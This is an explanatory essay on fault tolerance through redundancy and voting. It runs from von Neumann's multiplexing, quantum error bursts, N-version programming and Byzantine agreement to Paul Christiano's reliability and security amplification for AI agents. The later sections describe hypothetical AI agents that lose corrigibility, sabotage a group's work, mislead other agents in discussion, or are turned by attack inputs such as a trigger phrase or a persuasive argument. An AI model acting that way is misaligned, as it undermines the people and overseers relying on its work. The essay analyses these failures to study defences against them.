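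Six large bursts of errors, about one an hour, accounted for the failures at the highest distances. Each affected around 30 neighbouring qubits and took about 400 microseconds, or several hundred cycles, to fade. The full distance-29 code made no errors, but Google attributed this to lucky guesses during the worst bursts. Google's changes to the components lowered the error floor by a factor of about 10,000, which longer codes alone could not have done.

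Google did not know in 2024 what caused the remaining bursts. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (2025), Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues ran a repetition code on part of a chip and monitored the neighboring qubits for eight hours. They found 105 bursts, and errors in the code generally rose together with a particular error in the monitored qubits. Radiation was lowering the qubits' frequencies for about a millisecond at a time. They consider these shifts a "plausible explanation" for the 2024 floor. After they changed the circuit to cancel slow frequency shifts, bursts lasted about 10 microseconds, or roughly ten cycles. These shorter bursts are much less damaging but still affect many qubits at once. *Qubit error bursts in superconducting quantum processors of Quantum Inspire* (2026) still describes such bursts as the performance limit of the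 best error-correction experiments.

Redundancy can still work during a shared event that only raises the error rate temporarily. Suppose a disturbance raises the error rate of von Neumann's NAND gates from 0.5 to 1 per cent. This is still below his limit of 1.07 per cent, so large enough bundles will remain reliable. At 2 per cent, his design no longer guarantees reliability, however large the bundles are. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) found a similar theoretical limit for the toric code, a two-dimensional quantum code. Once rare events push the noise above the code's usual threshold, enlarging the code no longer makes it reliable. The repetition code keeps a threshold under such events, though its failure rate can be much higher than without them.

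### Questions that are hard for every copy

Copies can also fail together without any outside event, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that copies err 5 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of questions and 55 per cent of the time on the other 20 per cent. One copy is wrong on

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%

of all questions. For any given question the copies err independently, so the formula for three votes applies to each group separately. Voting lowers the error on easy questions from 5 to 0.7 per cent, and raises it on hard ones from 55 to 57.5 per cent.

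| Copies voting | Error with easy and hard questions | Error if every question had a 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 101 | 16.9% | less than 10⁻¹² % |
| Very many | 20.0% | approaches 0 |

The vote is most accurate with five copies and gets worse as more are added. By 51 copies it is wrong more often than a single copy, and with enough copies it answers every easy question correctly and every hard question wrongly. Von Neumann's premise requires the error bound to hold for each input, so an average error of 15 per cent does not show that the premise holds, even though it is below the 16.7 per cent limit for a majority voter.

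Varying difficulty is enough to make separately built copies fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent over all questions. Here, two copies are both wrong on 6.25 per cent of questions, compared with 2.25 per cent under independence. Somebody who did not know which questions were hard would see the copies as dependent.

Bundling can also fail when gates are usually wrong for a particular combination of inputs. Nearly all the gates in an executive stage receive the same combination, because only a few lines carry wrong values. If NAND gates erred 60 per cent of the time when both inputs were on, most of the output bundle would be wrong whenever that combination arose. A restoring stage would then strengthen the wrong value.

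### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from triplicated hardware, but hardware often fails because it wears out, while programs fail because their authors made mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that parts wearing out independently does not imply that design faults are independent.

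Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at universities in Virginia and California write 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

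The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' separate failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

In their table of joint failures, one program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one program from California failed on all of those tests too. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. A vote between these two and any third program could not produce a correct majority on any of the 323 tests, so it would do no better than the Virginia program alone.

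Many of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had caused the most trouble. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also considered that ordinary testing might remove the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones.

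Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one application and fairly short programs. It showed only that N-version programming can be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that the method fails. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating the original claims. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

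More testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently in the most critical systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10 billion runs, and checking that would take well over 10 billion tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

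### Answers that a vote can compare

A majority gate helps only if its three inputs would agree if nothing had failed. Identical copies carrying yes/no signals always meet this condition, but copies that differ may not. In an earlier project with the same missile problem, programs that did their arithmetic in a different order got slightly different results, and the comparison counted some correct answers as failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. The Airbus A310's flap control system uses two programs and disconnects if they differ by more than a set threshold, which works because the crew can land without the system.

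Von Neumann considered letting the share of lines that are on in a bundle represent any number between 0 and 1, instead of only "no" or "yes", so that the bundle could carry much more information. But a restoring stage pushes each bundle towards a few fixed levels, which would erase the number. Without restoration, each operation adds random variation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of lines in the bundle. Von Neumann put this at about 1 per cent for 20,000 lines, and expected that after a moderate number of operations the values would look more like random samples than like mathematics. He thought nerves might manage with such signals because their chains of operations are short.

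### Machines without a safe wiring plan

Von Neumann's bundles depend on an intricate pattern of wires, and Gács pointed out that von Neumann had to assume faults never affect it. We can treat occasional errors in short wires as gate faults. If each wire into a two-input gate flips its signal with probability ω, the gate's error is at most ε + 2ω. However, larger machines need longer wires, and Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, considers it natural to assume that a wire's error approaches one half as its length grows. Under that assumption, no fixed error bound ε below one half holds for machines of every size.

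Gács's 1986 machine is a row of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Any organisation the machine uses to correct errors exists only in the cells' states, so faults can corrupt it like any other data. The machine therefore has to repair its own organisation while it computes.

Simple voting doesn't work in a row of cells. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, a single wrong cell corrects itself at the next step, but two adjacent wrong cells keep each other wrong. New faults keep creating such pairs, and Gács estimated that the row loses its memory after about 1/p² steps, where p is the chance of a fault. If p is 1 per cent, that is 10,000 steps.

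Gács's solution is a hierarchy in which a block of cells simulates one cell of the same kind of machine, but with a lower error rate. Blocks of blocks simulate a still more reliable cell, and so on. The number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size. Space and time each increase by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the size, whereas von Neumann's bundles need only a logarithmic factor. Gács warned readers that the proof was more complicated than they would expect.

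An extra dimension makes voting much easier. Andrei Toom proved that an infinite two-dimensional grid can store a bit reliably if each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. Any island of wrong cells then shrinks, because the cell at its north-eastern corner is outvoted by two correct neighbours. A three-dimensional machine can use this rule by repeating each cell of a row over a square slice. The cells vote within slices and compute across them, without slowing the machine down.

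Gács called this the simplest design for reliable computation yet proposed. Simulations suggested that Toom's memory could tolerate error rates up to about 5 per cent, although the best proof Gács cited needed a rate below one in 10 million. The difficulty is that every correction turns some energy into heat, and a solid block would need a separate supply line to each cell to bring energy in and take heat out. Gács's two-dimensional design of 1989 avoids this problem and uses only a constant factor more space, but it needs a hierarchy again.

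In all these machines, a fault can put a cell into any state, but it never changes the rule that the cell follows afterwards.

### Faults that somebody aims

Gács assumes, among other things, that faults "do not conspire". Von Neumann's 2,500-tube computer shows how much this matters. With multiplexing it has 105 million gates, and if ε is 0.5 per cent, about 525,000 of them fail each time they all operate. If these faults are spread at random, each layer of 14,000 gates has about 70 of them, which does no harm. An attacker who could choose where to place the same number of faults could push more than 7 per cent of a bundle's lines into error with at most 981 faults in its last layer, and so could spoil 535 of the 2,500 bundles at once.

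Expander wiring gives partial protection against an attacker who chooses where faults occur. An attacker who can corrupt only a small share of every layer gains nothing by choosing the positions, but one who can concentrate faults in a single layer is still dangerous.

Byzantine agreement deals with participants who may lie, and may tell different lies to different people. One participant sends a "yes" or "no" to the rest. All the honest ones must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, it must be the value that was sent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains why three participants cannot do this if one of them may lie. Suppose B hears "yes" from the sender A, while C reports that A said "no". Either C is lying, in which case B must settle on "yes", or A told them different things. B cannot tell which, so B has to choose "yes" in both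 cases. If A was the liar, C heard "no" from A and hears from B that A said "yes", so by the same reasoning C has to choose "no", and the two honest participants disagree.

Four participants can reach agreement even if one of them lies. The three receivers tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority of the three values. If the sender is honest, each honest receiver has the true value from the sender and from the other honest receiver, and these two values outvote the liar's. If the sender is the liar, all three receivers are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result.

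Tolerating m liars requires at least 3m + 1 participants, so fewer than a third may lie. An ordinary vote can tolerate almost half, because a wrong line that branches carries the same wrong value to every gate. The participants also need m + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, so tolerating ten liars takes at least 31 participants and up to 11 rounds. Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, because a sender who signs two different values exposes the lie. With or without signatures, the participants are guaranteed to agree, but a lying sender can still lead them all to agree on something false.

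An attacker who can reverse any gate's output can defeat every circuit with a single output line by reversing the last gate. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma (1997), in *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates*, limited the attacker to short-circuit faults, in which a gate passes on one of its inputs instead of computing. A short-circuited AND gate still gives the right output when its inputs agree, so redundancy can help. Suppose two AND gates both receive x and y, and feed their outputs to a third AND gate. If one of the first two wrongly outputs 1, the other still outputs 0, and so does the last gate. If the last gate is short-circuited, it passes on a correct value from one of the others. The three gates therefore compute the AND of x and y correctly despite any one short-circuit fault, but some pairs of faults can make the output wrong.

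*Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko, Gelles and colleagues, 2019) extends this to whole formulas. It converts a formula into one that still gives the right answer when an attacker who knows the formula and its input short-circuits fewer than one fifth of the gates on each path from input to output. The new formula's size is at most a fixed power of the original's, but tolerating a larger share of faults would make it grow exponentially. The result depends on the restriction to short circuits as much as on the redundancy. It would fail against an attacker who could make a gate output "yes" when both its inputs are "no".

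Computer scientists have also tried to apply fault tolerance to security. In *Building Reliable Secure Computing Systems Out Of Unreliable Insecure Components*, Dobson and Randell (1986) drew parallels between the two fields and criticised the usual reliance on a Trusted Computing Base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure. They proposed using fault-tolerance techniques to build secure systems instead.

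The parallel needs care when the data is secret, because every extra copy gives a thief another place to steal it. One solution is to split a file into fragments and scatter copies of each fragment over many machines. A thief who breaks into one machine gets only pieces of the file, and the owner can still rebuild it if that machine is lost.

Attacks also reintroduce the common-cause problem. *Schneider on Security* observes that Byzantine methods assume that one replica's failure is unlikely to affect another. The assumption is reasonable for accidents in physically separate machines with narrow connections between them. But an attack that works on one replica will probably work on the others too, and the attacker only has to repeat it. Using identical copies therefore doesn't help keep the number of compromised replicas below a third, so plain replication protects against accidents but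 doesn't make the system harder to attack.

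## Reliability amplification: voting among AI agents

In October 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, in which AI agents would vote to guard against each other's accidental misbehaviour. He planned to build very capable systems out of many runs of a weaker agent, but such a system misbehaves more often than a single run does unless something removes the errors.

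### Why combining agents makes them less reliable

Christiano's plan starts with capability amplification, which combines many runs of a fast, weak agent into a slower, more capable one. For example, an agent might answer a hard question by splitting it into ten smaller ones, giving each to a copy of itself and putting the answers together. Distillation then trains a new fast agent to reproduce what the slow combination does. The new agent replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI describes this method, iterated amplification, as a way to produce a training signal for tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system.

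The objection is that errors compound. Suppose the ten smaller answers are each bad 1 per cent of the time, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the whole. The whole is then bad with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%,

or about 10 per cent, as Christiano put it. If distillation copies this system faithfully, the next cycle combines ten agents that are each bad 9.6 per cent of the time, and the result is bad 63 per cent of the time. After a third cycle almost every answer is bad. A better agent at the start only delays this. If the first agent misbehaves once in a billion answers, nine cycles are enough to reach 63 per cent.

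The error probability of von Neumann's memory loop levelled off at one half because a second error cancels the first. Sabotage by one agent does not undo sabotage by another, so here the probability approaches 1. Once it is above one half, a single majority vote at the end increases it. If three systems are each bad 63 per cent of the time, at least two of them are bad 70 per cent of the time.

Assuming that one bad part spoils everything is pessimistic, since a group might notice a bad answer and discard it. Christiano acknowledged that a capability step could be designed to lose no reliability, but he thought this would be strictly harder than reliability amplification, so he preferred to treat the two problems separately. McCulloch had preferred the opposite approach for neurons, which he thought could correct errors while they computed.

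### What counts as a mostly benign agent

Christiano defined the problem in terms of policies, which are rules that determine how an agent responds to anything it observes. A policy is benign if it behaves acceptably on every input. Each run of the agent draws a policy at random from a distribution A. Christiano called A ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some distribution over benign policies is at most ε. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

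The draw gives an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. If ε is 1 per cent, then on average 99 runs in 100 produce an agent that cooperates on every question, and the remaining run produces one that does as much harm as it can.

The task is to build a new system, A⁺, that has abilities similar to A's but is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. A⁺ may use any number of copies of A but must respond within a time limit, such as a day.

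Feder similarly described a noisy gate as one that works perfectly most of the time and otherwise gives a random output. Christiano also assumed that parts fail at random, but allowed a failed part to behave as harmfully as possible. Gács made the same two assumptions about his cells, which fail at random but can end up in any state. Unlike a bad cell, a bad agent can also try to persuade the others.

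### Three agents and an approval vote

For a single decision, the protocol has four steps:

1. Draw three agents from A.
2. Let them talk for a while, and then have each propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, the action is aligned too. Two or three agents are adversarial with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent, and the group then probably fails. The hard case is one adversarial agent and two aligned ones, which happens 2.9 per cent of the time for the same ε.

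Choosing at random among the three proposals would not reduce the error. The probability that one of the three agents is bad is about 3ε, and its proposal is chosen one time in three, so the error is still about ε. The vote helps only if aligned agents can recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better than chance. The table assumes that every agent approves its own proposal and that the bad agent approves no other.

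| What the two aligned agents do | Approvals for each aligned proposal | Approvals for the bad proposal | Chance that the bad proposal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each other's proposals only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Approve only their own | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Approve each other's, and one also approves the bad one | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Approve everything | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If both aligned agents are fooled, the vote is worse than picking at random. Let q be the chance that the bad proposal wins when exactly one agent is bad. Assuming that two bad agents always get their way, the group's error is

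δ = 3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at 1 per cent, the error stays at about 1 per cent if q is one third. It falls to 0.32 per cent if q is 10 per cent, and to 0.03 per cent if the aligned agents never make a mistake.

The vote can be repeated with a group of three in place of each agent. If recognition is perfect, two rounds and nine agents reduce the error from 1 per cent to less than one in a million. If q stays at 10 per cent, each round removes only about 70 per cent of the error, so reducing it a thousandfold takes six rounds and 729 agents. Christiano's argument requires only a small advantage over chance, but the size of that advantage largely determines how many agents the method needs.

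The agents both propose and vote, so there is no separate voting gate with its own error rate. A program still has to count the approvals, but ordinary computers make far fewer errors than the agents. The limit that von Neumann found in the last gate therefore matters very little here.

### When one decision depends on the last

An agent that takes a series of actions often follows a plan that exists only in its own memory. Suppose three agents are writing a computer program and each has a different design in mind. They vote, and the first file of one agent's design wins. The other two do not know the rest of that design. If the winning agent later turns out to be adversarial, they cannot replace it, so the group has in effect chosen a single agent for the whole job.

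Christiano's solution needs a stronger assumption about the agents. The group must be able to develop a shared state that serves the same purpose as any private state one agent could build up. The programmers, for example, would have to agree on a design that all three understand before writing the first file. If one then fails, the other two can carry on. He added that two agents sharing a state would also be enough, as long as the third could judge between them if one failed later.

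Von Neumann's machines meet this condition automatically, because every line in a bundle carries the same message and the wiring is fixed in advance. The condition is harder for agents to meet, because the shared state has to contain everything that matters about the plan, and an adversarial agent may be able to write to it.

Christiano included the approval vote in his code for ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification. He then moved reliability from the list of things that would fail to the list of things that needed improvement.

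### Three differences from redundant computation

Christiano listed three ways voting agents differ from an ordinary computation that runs three times and takes the majority answer. He also wrote that the problem would be impossible to solve if formalised as he had stated it.

**There may be no unique right answer.** Correct runs of an ordinary computation agree, but aligned agents may propose different actions that are all acceptable. In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, so each run has a 1 per cent chance of being bad. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can reduce the error below 1 per cent. Three runs give three different answers 97 per cent of the time, so there is usually no majority. A million runs don't help, because each answer appears about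 10,000 times.

This example shows why the general problem is impossible. The definition of ε-close covers how often agents are aligned, but not whether they can recognise a good answer from another agent. Approval voting depends on that ability, because it turns a question with many right answers into a separate yes/no question about each proposal. Aligned agents might agree on whether a proposal is acceptable even when they would not have thought of it themselves.

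**The agents must have similar abilities.** If each run produces a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε, a superintelligence in a discussion with two humans will probably get the outcome it wants. Runs of a single trained model may be safer in this respect, because a misbehaving run starts with the same abilities as the others.

An adversary that cannot get its own proposal adopted can still influence which of the two aligned proposals wins. Suppose each aligned proposal has a 5 per cent chance of containing a subtle flaw that only the adversary can see. At least one of the two is flawed 9.75 per cent of the time, and the adversary can then approve a flawed one. With ε at 1 per cent, this raises the failure rate by about 0.14 percentage points, more than four times the 0.03 per cent from having two bad agents. Christiano thought aligned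 agents could counteract this by choosing the better proposal if the adversary were no smarter than they are, but would have no defence against flaws they could not anticipate.

Conversation also makes the votes less independent. Von Neumann's three copies share no gates, so a fault in one cannot spread to another before the vote. Agents need to talk to reach a consensus, which lets a bad agent mislead two good ones.

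Voting gives each agent less time to think. Ordinary redundancy triples the equipment without making any copy worse. But an agent with a day to choose an action now has to spend part of that day arguing for its proposal and criticising the others. Christiano said it was unclear whether the group could make up for this, so voting may make the agents safer but less capable.

### Steps that add errors and steps that remove them

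Christiano's cycle has the same two parts as a multiplexed gate. Capability amplification corresponds to the executive stage, which does new work and adds errors. Reliability amplification corresponds to the restoring stage, which removes those errors without doing new work. Christiano appealed to redundant computation in general and did not name von Neumann.

As with von Neumann's gates, the pair works only if the parts are good enough to begin with. Suppose the capability step combines ten agents, which raises a small error from ε to about 10ε. The reliability step then takes a vote among three of these combinations. If recognition is perfect, the vote turns an error of η into about 3η². The two steps together give

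ε → 10ε → 3(10ε)² = 300ε².

The result is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300, or 0.33 per cent. The exact formulas give a slightly higher limit of 0.35 per cent. The table uses these formulas to compare an agent that is bad 0.1 per cent of the time with one that is bad 1 per cent of the time.

| Cycles | Error, starting at 0.1% | Error, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.030% | 2.6% |
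| 2 | 0.0026% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 85.6% |

After three cycles the better agent has become about 5,000 times more reliable, and the other is nearly always bad.

The limit depends on the design, as von Neumann's 0.73 per cent did. Voting twice after each capability step raises it to about 1.9 per cent, which is enough to save the worse agent, but this takes nine combinations instead of three. Voting first lets the starting agent be bad up to about one time in 30. Christiano's code votes immediately before it combines agents, so an error rate of 1 per cent first falls to 0.03 per cent and then rises only to 0.3 per cent.

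### The trade between capability and reliability

The vote may reduce the agents' abilities, so one capability step may not be enough to make up for it. Suppose it takes N capability steps to more than offset what one vote costs in ability. Those steps multiply the error by 10^N, and the vote then leaves 3(10^N ε)². The cycle improves reliability only if

ε < 1/(3 × 100^N).

This is 1/300 for one step, 1/30,000 for two, and 1/300,000,000 for four. Christiano's general argument has the same form. As long as voting reduces the error faster than in proportion to ε, some starting error is small enough for both capability and reliability to increase, though it may have to be extremely small.

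He expected reality to be less favourable. Aligned agents will sometimes fail to recognise a bad proposal, and if they do so at a fixed rate, each vote only divides a small error by a constant. Let a vote divide the error by R and reduce capability by Δ, and let a capability step multiply the error by R′ and increase capability by Δ′. Christiano's condition is then

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The condition follows from counting steps. To keep the error from growing over m capability steps, the system needs at least m log R′/log R votes. Those votes reduce capability by m(log R′/log R)Δ, which must be less than the mΔ′ gained from the capability steps.

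If the capability step combines ten agents, R′ is 10. When ε is small, R is 1/(3q), where q is the chance that a single bad agent wins.

| Chance that a single bad agent wins (q) | Each vote divides the error by | Votes needed per capability step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 21.9 |

If q is 10 per cent, a capability step has to gain about twice as much as a vote loses. If q is 30 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance, the step has to gain 22 times as much. Twenty-two rounds of voting would take 31 billion agents. So a small advantage over chance, though enough in principle, may be useless in practice.

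Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Checking it requires a measure of capability in which gains and losses add up, and he did not give one. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a related critique of his wider approach. Its author could not find a concrete set-up in which the whole scheme works, and thought that some of Christiano's answers to one difficulty would make others worse. The same complaint applies here, since more discussion might lower q but would leave the agents less time to think.

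### What distillation saves and what it adds

Each vote combines three systems into one, so n rounds of voting need 3ⁿ copies of the original agent. Von Neumann's first construction grew at this rate for the same reason. If each cycle also includes a ten-way capability step, it multiplies the work by 30, and six cycles would take 729 million runs to produce one answer.

Distillation removes this growth. After each cycle, developers train a single fast agent to behave like the 30 runs, and the next cycle starts from that agent. Producing one training example then takes 30 runs of the current agent, however many cycles came before.

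Von Neumann could not split a wire carrying the result of one vote to supply the inputs for the next, because splitting the wire would copy any error to every branch. Copying a trained agent is safe only if each run makes errors independently of the others. If training has given the agent a permanent fault, every copy has it and the next vote cannot remove it.

Training also adds errors of its own. Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits how reliable the final system can be. Suppose distillation adds a fresh error of d each time. The cycle is then approximately

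ε → 300ε² + d.

The error settles at the smaller solution of 300ε² − ε + d = 0, which is

ε₀ = (1 − √(1 − 1200d))/600.

There is a solution only if d is at most 1/1200, or 0.083 per cent. If d is 0.05 per cent, the error settles at 0.061 per cent, provided it starts below 0.27 per cent. If d is 0.1 per cent, the error grows with every cycle, even though the vote itself works perfectly. Von Neumann found the same kind of limit for a voter that makes errors, but here the new errors come from training.

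The choice of training method affects d. An agent that learns by imitation may copy its overseer's failures at the same rate. Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to get high scores from the overseer, already provides some protection. Suppose the overseer gives 1 to good actions and 0 to terrible ones, but fails 1 per cent of the time. A terrible action then scores at most 0.01 on average and a good one at least 0.99, so an agent that aims for the highest average still avoids the terrible action. Averaging over many judgments limits the effect of occasional failures, as voting does. But training never finds the best behaviour exactly, and any remaining chance of a bad decision grows again at the next capability step.

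The distilled agent must also behave well on inputs outside its training data. Rohin Shah summarised three possible methods in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019). Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the agent fail and trains it on them. Verification tries to prove that the agent meets a specification, and transparency tools let people inspect how it works. Shah doubted that any of these would give guarantees for large systems. Adversarial training has to find every way the agent could fail, and nobody can write down a full specification of what people want. He expected transparency to improve safety, but not to ensure that people would see and understand every possible failure.

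### Why would misbehaviour be random?

Christiano's proposal appeared again in early 2019 in an online series on iterated amplification, and Shah raised an objection in the comments. He first noted that the scheme seems to require the chance of failure to be small on every input. If an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes it fail on them even more often, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions.

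Shah therefore concluded that the scheme must be meant for a failure that doesn't depend on the question. The natural candidate was a loss of corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates honestly with its overseers and helps them correct its mistakes. Losing corrigibility would be a change in the agent's motives, and a single agent that had lost it might corrupt everything built on its answer.

But Shah could not see why an agent would lose its corrigibility at random. He expected a particular input to cause the loss, in which case the same input should affect nearly every copy. One possible reply was that the first agent sees only small, simple inputs that never cause trouble, and that capability amplification preserves this. Shah answered that such an agent would never misbehave, so voting would have no small probability of failure to reduce. He also asked whether reliability amplification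 would be needed if the methods for preventing worst-case failures worked perfectly. A week after covering the proposal in his newsletter, Shah wrote that he still had the same confusion.

Christiano partly addressed this when another reader asked whether the method relies on independent results, since three identical agents would be no use. He agreed, and explained that his definition requires a benign policy to be benign for all inputs. He treated agents that are benign on most inputs but fail on a small share as a separate problem. The all-inputs requirement is von Neumann's premise that the error bound holds for every combination of inputs. It makes the argument valid but gives no reason why real agents would satisfy it.

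As an example of a random failure, Christiano imagined in another essay that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and that a group of copies of him would want this only one day in a billion. If two normal copies could always outvote a third, a majority of three copies would give in on only about three days in a trillion. The example is not evidence that AI agents fail in this way, but researchers can measure how often the agents' errors coincide.

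Failures that depend on the input can still look random across agents if each agent has different weak points. Suppose every agent misbehaves on one input in 1,000, but the inputs differ from agent to agent. No agent is benign by Christiano's definition, because each fails on some inputs. But on any given input, a randomly chosen agent fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least two out of three fail about three times in a million, so a vote with perfect recognition would work.

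Three runs of one trained agent do not have this advantage, because they share the same weak points and still fail together on one input in 1,000. Distillation produces one trained agent per cycle. Developers could train three agents separately each time, at about three times the training cost, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

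## Security amplification: failures that every copy shares

Christiano conceded that voting among copies cannot stop every kind of misbehaviour. He gave the example of a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies read the same argument, all ten become saboteurs, and their vote confirms the sabotage. This is a common-cause failure, and somebody may have designed the argument to cause it. Christiano called such an input an attack, meaning a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to.

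In October 2016 he proposed security amplification, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. It tries to make the inputs that cause failure harder to find, whereas voting lowers the chance that an agent fails on a given input.

### Security as the difficulty of finding an attack

Christiano preferred to measure security by how much searching it takes to find an input that makes the agent fail, rather than by the share of all inputs that do, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Training can do the same harm as an attacker, because developers who train an AI to win people's approval reward whatever gets approval, including tricks, threats and messages that exploit a bug in the software that collects the judgments. An agent that learns to imitate people also inherits their weak points.

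The task is to turn an agent A into a more secure system A⁺. Developers can then distil A⁺ into a new fast agent and repeat the process. Suppose an attacker needs 10⁸ tries to find an attack on the first agent, and each round multiplies that number by 1,000. After four rounds the attacker needs 10²⁰ tries. The cycle removes only the weak points that came from the original human, so the ones that training adds remain a separate problem.

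Christiano also required the method to work without anyone discovering what the weak points are, because the attacker may be smarter than the defenders.

### Reading an input that nobody sees whole

Christiano's method, meta-execution, lets many copies of an agent process an input that no single copy sees in full. The copies exchange messages, each containing text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A pointer is a label, such as [red], for something that the copy reading the message has not opened.

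The process starts when one copy receives the question "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The copy can then do four things:

1. Open a pointer and read the message behind it.
2. Create a new copy.
3. Send a message to a copy and read its reply.
4. Finish by sending its own reply to whoever asked.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research group Ought, gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. The whole list is too long to send to one person, but a pointer to it fits in a short message. To find the smallest element, for instance, a copy can treat the list as a first element and a remainder. It asks a second copy for the smallest element of the remainder, and a third copy whether that element or the first one is smaller. The second copy splits the remainder in the same way.

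A fixed budget, such as a billion operations, keeps the questions from multiplying forever, because each copy must give part of its budget to any copy it consults.

The copies start by asking what an agent should do with an input, so they can decide how to handle the input before anyone reads it. A reader asked *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, contrasting this approach with starting from the specific question the user wants answered. Christiano's hope for security depends on this extra step, because it lets the copies control how they divide an input chosen by an attacker and how they describe its parts to each other.

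### A magic phrase

Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of it. An attacker who knows this can make the agent fail just by including those three words in a message.

In meta-execution, the first copy receives something like "the string with list of characters [x]". Other copies group the characters into words, and a separate copy reads each word and can answer questions about it. Further copies use pointers to build up the meaning of the sentence as an assertion that somebody has property [y], where [y] means not having property [z], and [z] means currently performing action [w]. The system can understand the sentence although no copy has seen its three words together.

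A copy might still write the phrase by chance in a message to another. The copies don't know which phrase to avoid, but they can vary their wording at random. If a copy chooses among ten wordings for each of three parts of a sentence, any particular combination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. The attacker then has to create a situation that makes the copies likely to write the phrase despite this variation, which Christiano expected to be much harder.

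Random wording turns a failure that happens every time into one that happens only sometimes. Voting can then make it rarer, as long as each run chooses its wording independently. This partly answers Shah's doubt about why agents would misbehave at random, since copies that handle the same input differently don't necessarily fail together.

Errors still compound in long computations. If a run contains 1,000 sentences that each have a 1/1,000 chance of becoming the phrase, the phrase appears in most runs, and voting no longer helps. The method also needs an agent that is already fairly secure. Christiano thought it could not help an agent that failed on a phrase as common as "one more".

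### An argument that convinces at every level

Some arguments might persuade people of almost anything, true or not. Splitting up the words doesn't help, because the system eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested that the copies could judge it more abstractly. They would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and decide how to check this before opening those pointers.

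He also proposed a test for whether an argument had convinced somebody for bad reasons. If you learn in advance that you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, you might as well believe X now. But if you learn exactly how the argument will persuade you, and this gives you no reason to believe X, your evaluation would be faulty. Copies could apply the test by examining a record of the steps that led another copy to its conclusion.

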